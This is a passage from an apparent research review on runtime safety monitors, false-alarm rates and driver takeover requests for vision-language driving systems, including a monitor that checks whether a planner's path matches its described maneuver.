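Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, set an hourly limit from the start. They tuned a road-works detector to allow at most five false detections an hour, and it produced 2.6 an hour in their test. Their system combines an object detector with a second model that compares the whole image with a text description. It then smooths the confidence over time:

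smoothed confidence = 0.3 × new value + 0.7 × previous smoothed value.

If the confidence jumps from zero to 80%, the smoothed value takes six frames to exceed the detector's 70% threshold for entering a work zone. At the system's 15 frames a second, this delay is 0.4 seconds, small compared with a ten-second time budget.

The timing was much less accurate than the calculation suggests. In a test on 490 video sequences, the system detected 96.5% of the work zones but predicted only 43% of the actual transitions, such as entering a work zone, to within 30 frames. In a handover, detecting road works a few seconds late could use up much of the time the driver has to take over. The rate of 2.6 false detections an hour is also for only one type of hazard, and ten independent detectors with the same rate would produce 26 an hour.

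In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested a filter on a monitor that raises a flag when the planned path of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 does not match the maneuver the model describes. The filter, which requires two flags in a row, raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. For every 100 mismatches, it would remove about 56 of 64 false alarms and lose 28 correct ones.

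Among 100 cases with reliable descriptions, Yu and colleagues found 26 in which the path did not match the description. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, as were two paths that did match their descriptions. Even a perfect mismatch detector would therefore have raised 19 needless alarms in this set and missed two dangers.

Filtering can also delay warnings. *ReAP* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robot arms, compares monitors on how early they raise alarms, how many failures they catch and how often their alarms are false. For one robot model, a monitor with a long average warning time caught few failures, while another was more accurate overall but raised its alarms late.

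#### Setting a limit for the whole drive

Even a small chance of a false alarm at each check can produce many false alarms an hour. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) tested a system that listens for hidden hazards. When the researchers allowed false alarms in 1% of the short time windows, the system produced 58 an hour. At 5%, it produced 262. These rates are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes without hazards, so each false alarm added almost ten to the hourly rate.

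*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode instead. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function meant to show that a system will stay out of unsafe states. The monitor collects evidence against it at every step and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. While the certificate is valid, the chance of an alarm by step t is at most

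α × a^−(K − t),

where K is the last step, α is the limit for the whole episode and a ≥ 1 controls how much of that limit the monitor saves for later. With α = 5% and a = 1.1, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.7% until 20 steps before the end. A higher value of a prevents more early false alarms but can also delay genuine ones.

A per-episode limit on false alarms still has to suit the length of the drive. If each episode lasted one minute, a 5% limit would allow up to three false alarms an hour on average.

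### What a full evaluation has to measure

An alarm that catches fewer dangers can still prevent more crashes if it gives drivers more time to take over. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 dangers would each cause a crash if nobody intervened. One alarm catches 95% of them with three seconds left, and drivers fail in 30% of those takeovers. Another catches only 80%, but with ten seconds left, and drivers fail in 5%. The first leads to 335 crashes (50 missed dangers and 285 failed takeovers) and the second to 240 (200 missed dangers and 40 failed takeovers). An evaluation therefore has to cover the car and the driver together.

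| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Missed dangers | The share of dangerous events, not frames, without a request |
| Needless requests | The number per hour of ordinary driving |
| Time budget | The full range of times drivers had, including the shortest |
| Takeover quality | Speed, distance to hazards, steering and braking until driving is stable |
| Crashes of car and driver together | All crashes, including those after a needless request or without one |

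Researchers can identify needless requests by testing each dangerous scene alongside a harmless version. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* used such pairs in simulation to check whether additional training had made driving models too cautious. After the training, one model, AutoVLA, safely passed 78.5% of the dangerous scenes, up from 59.5%, while its progress score in the harmless versions fell slightly, from 0.948 to 0.915. Researchers could use the same method to count takeover requests in the harmless versions.

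The hourly rate of needless requests has to be measured in ordinary driving, where dangers are rare. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 162 hours of real driving, including 1,793 cases in which drivers switched assistance off. It scores predictions by false alarms per hour and warning time. Without the driver's steering and pedal inputs, the models tested predicted these takeovers hardly better than chance. But drivers often take over to turn or change lanes, so this result does not show that dangers are equally hard to predict. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also reports how many real takeovers a method detects at set false-alarm rates, but cautions that these false-alarm rates are not per hour of driving.

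Missed dangers are much harder to count on real roads than needless requests. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one accident caused by a sensing error per billion hours. Verifying this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars. Researchers can instead stage dangers in simulation, measure the share the car misses and multiply it by an estimate of how often such dangers occur. A car that met one danger every 1,000 hours and missed 10% of them would miss one every 10,000 hours. This estimate becomes less accurate the more the staged dangers differ from real ones.

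Measuring how well drivers take over requires human participants. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) had each participant take over nine times in a simulator, with seven seconds to avoid a collision ahead, and combined driving measurements with questionnaires. But every takeover request in that study was justified. To learn how drivers respond to a real alarm system, researchers would also have to include needless requests in a realistic proportion.

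### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No closed-loop study appears to have combined counterfactual reasoning, abstention and real drivers. Several come close on one side or the other.

*Jev with Foresight* (2026) presents a driving agent that predicts the result of each of five possible meta-actions over the next two seconds. These predictions reduced collisions in simulation and in replayed real traffic. However, the agent received the exact positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. It also does not estimate its own uncertainty, so it has no basis for requesting a takeover. *AutoAgent0* (2026) rejects plans that fail its safety check. If none passes, the car brakes, but the braking itself does not have to pass the check.

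Xiong and colleagues also connected their monitor to automatic braking. In simulated emergencies, one planner's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. All the scenarios were dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would brake needlessly.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) tested drivers in a simulator during a memory task. The takeover requests came at random times between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving began and were not triggered by model uncertainty.

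| Study | Does the system check plans first? | What happens if it finds no acceptable plan? | Who took part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jev with Foresight* | Yes, by predicting their results | No such option | Nobody |
| *AutoAgent0* | Yes | The car brakes | Nobody |
| Xiong and colleagues | Yes, for collision risk | The car brakes | Nobody |
| AURA | Yes, for obstacles | A remote operator takes over | Operators of a sidewalk robot |
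| Sun and colleagues | No | Not tested | 41 drivers in a simulator |
| *Adaptive Time Budgets* | No | Not tested | Drivers in a simulator |

Tests in real cars are also rare. *DrivingBench* (2026), in which general-purpose VLM agents drive a Toyota Corolla, notes that earlier evaluations mostly used questions about recorded scenes or simulated driving. The two lines of research share some tools. Sun and colleagues built their driving simulator on CARLA, the software in which Marques and colleagues tested SLLCP, so researchers could study a driver and a monitor in the same simulation.
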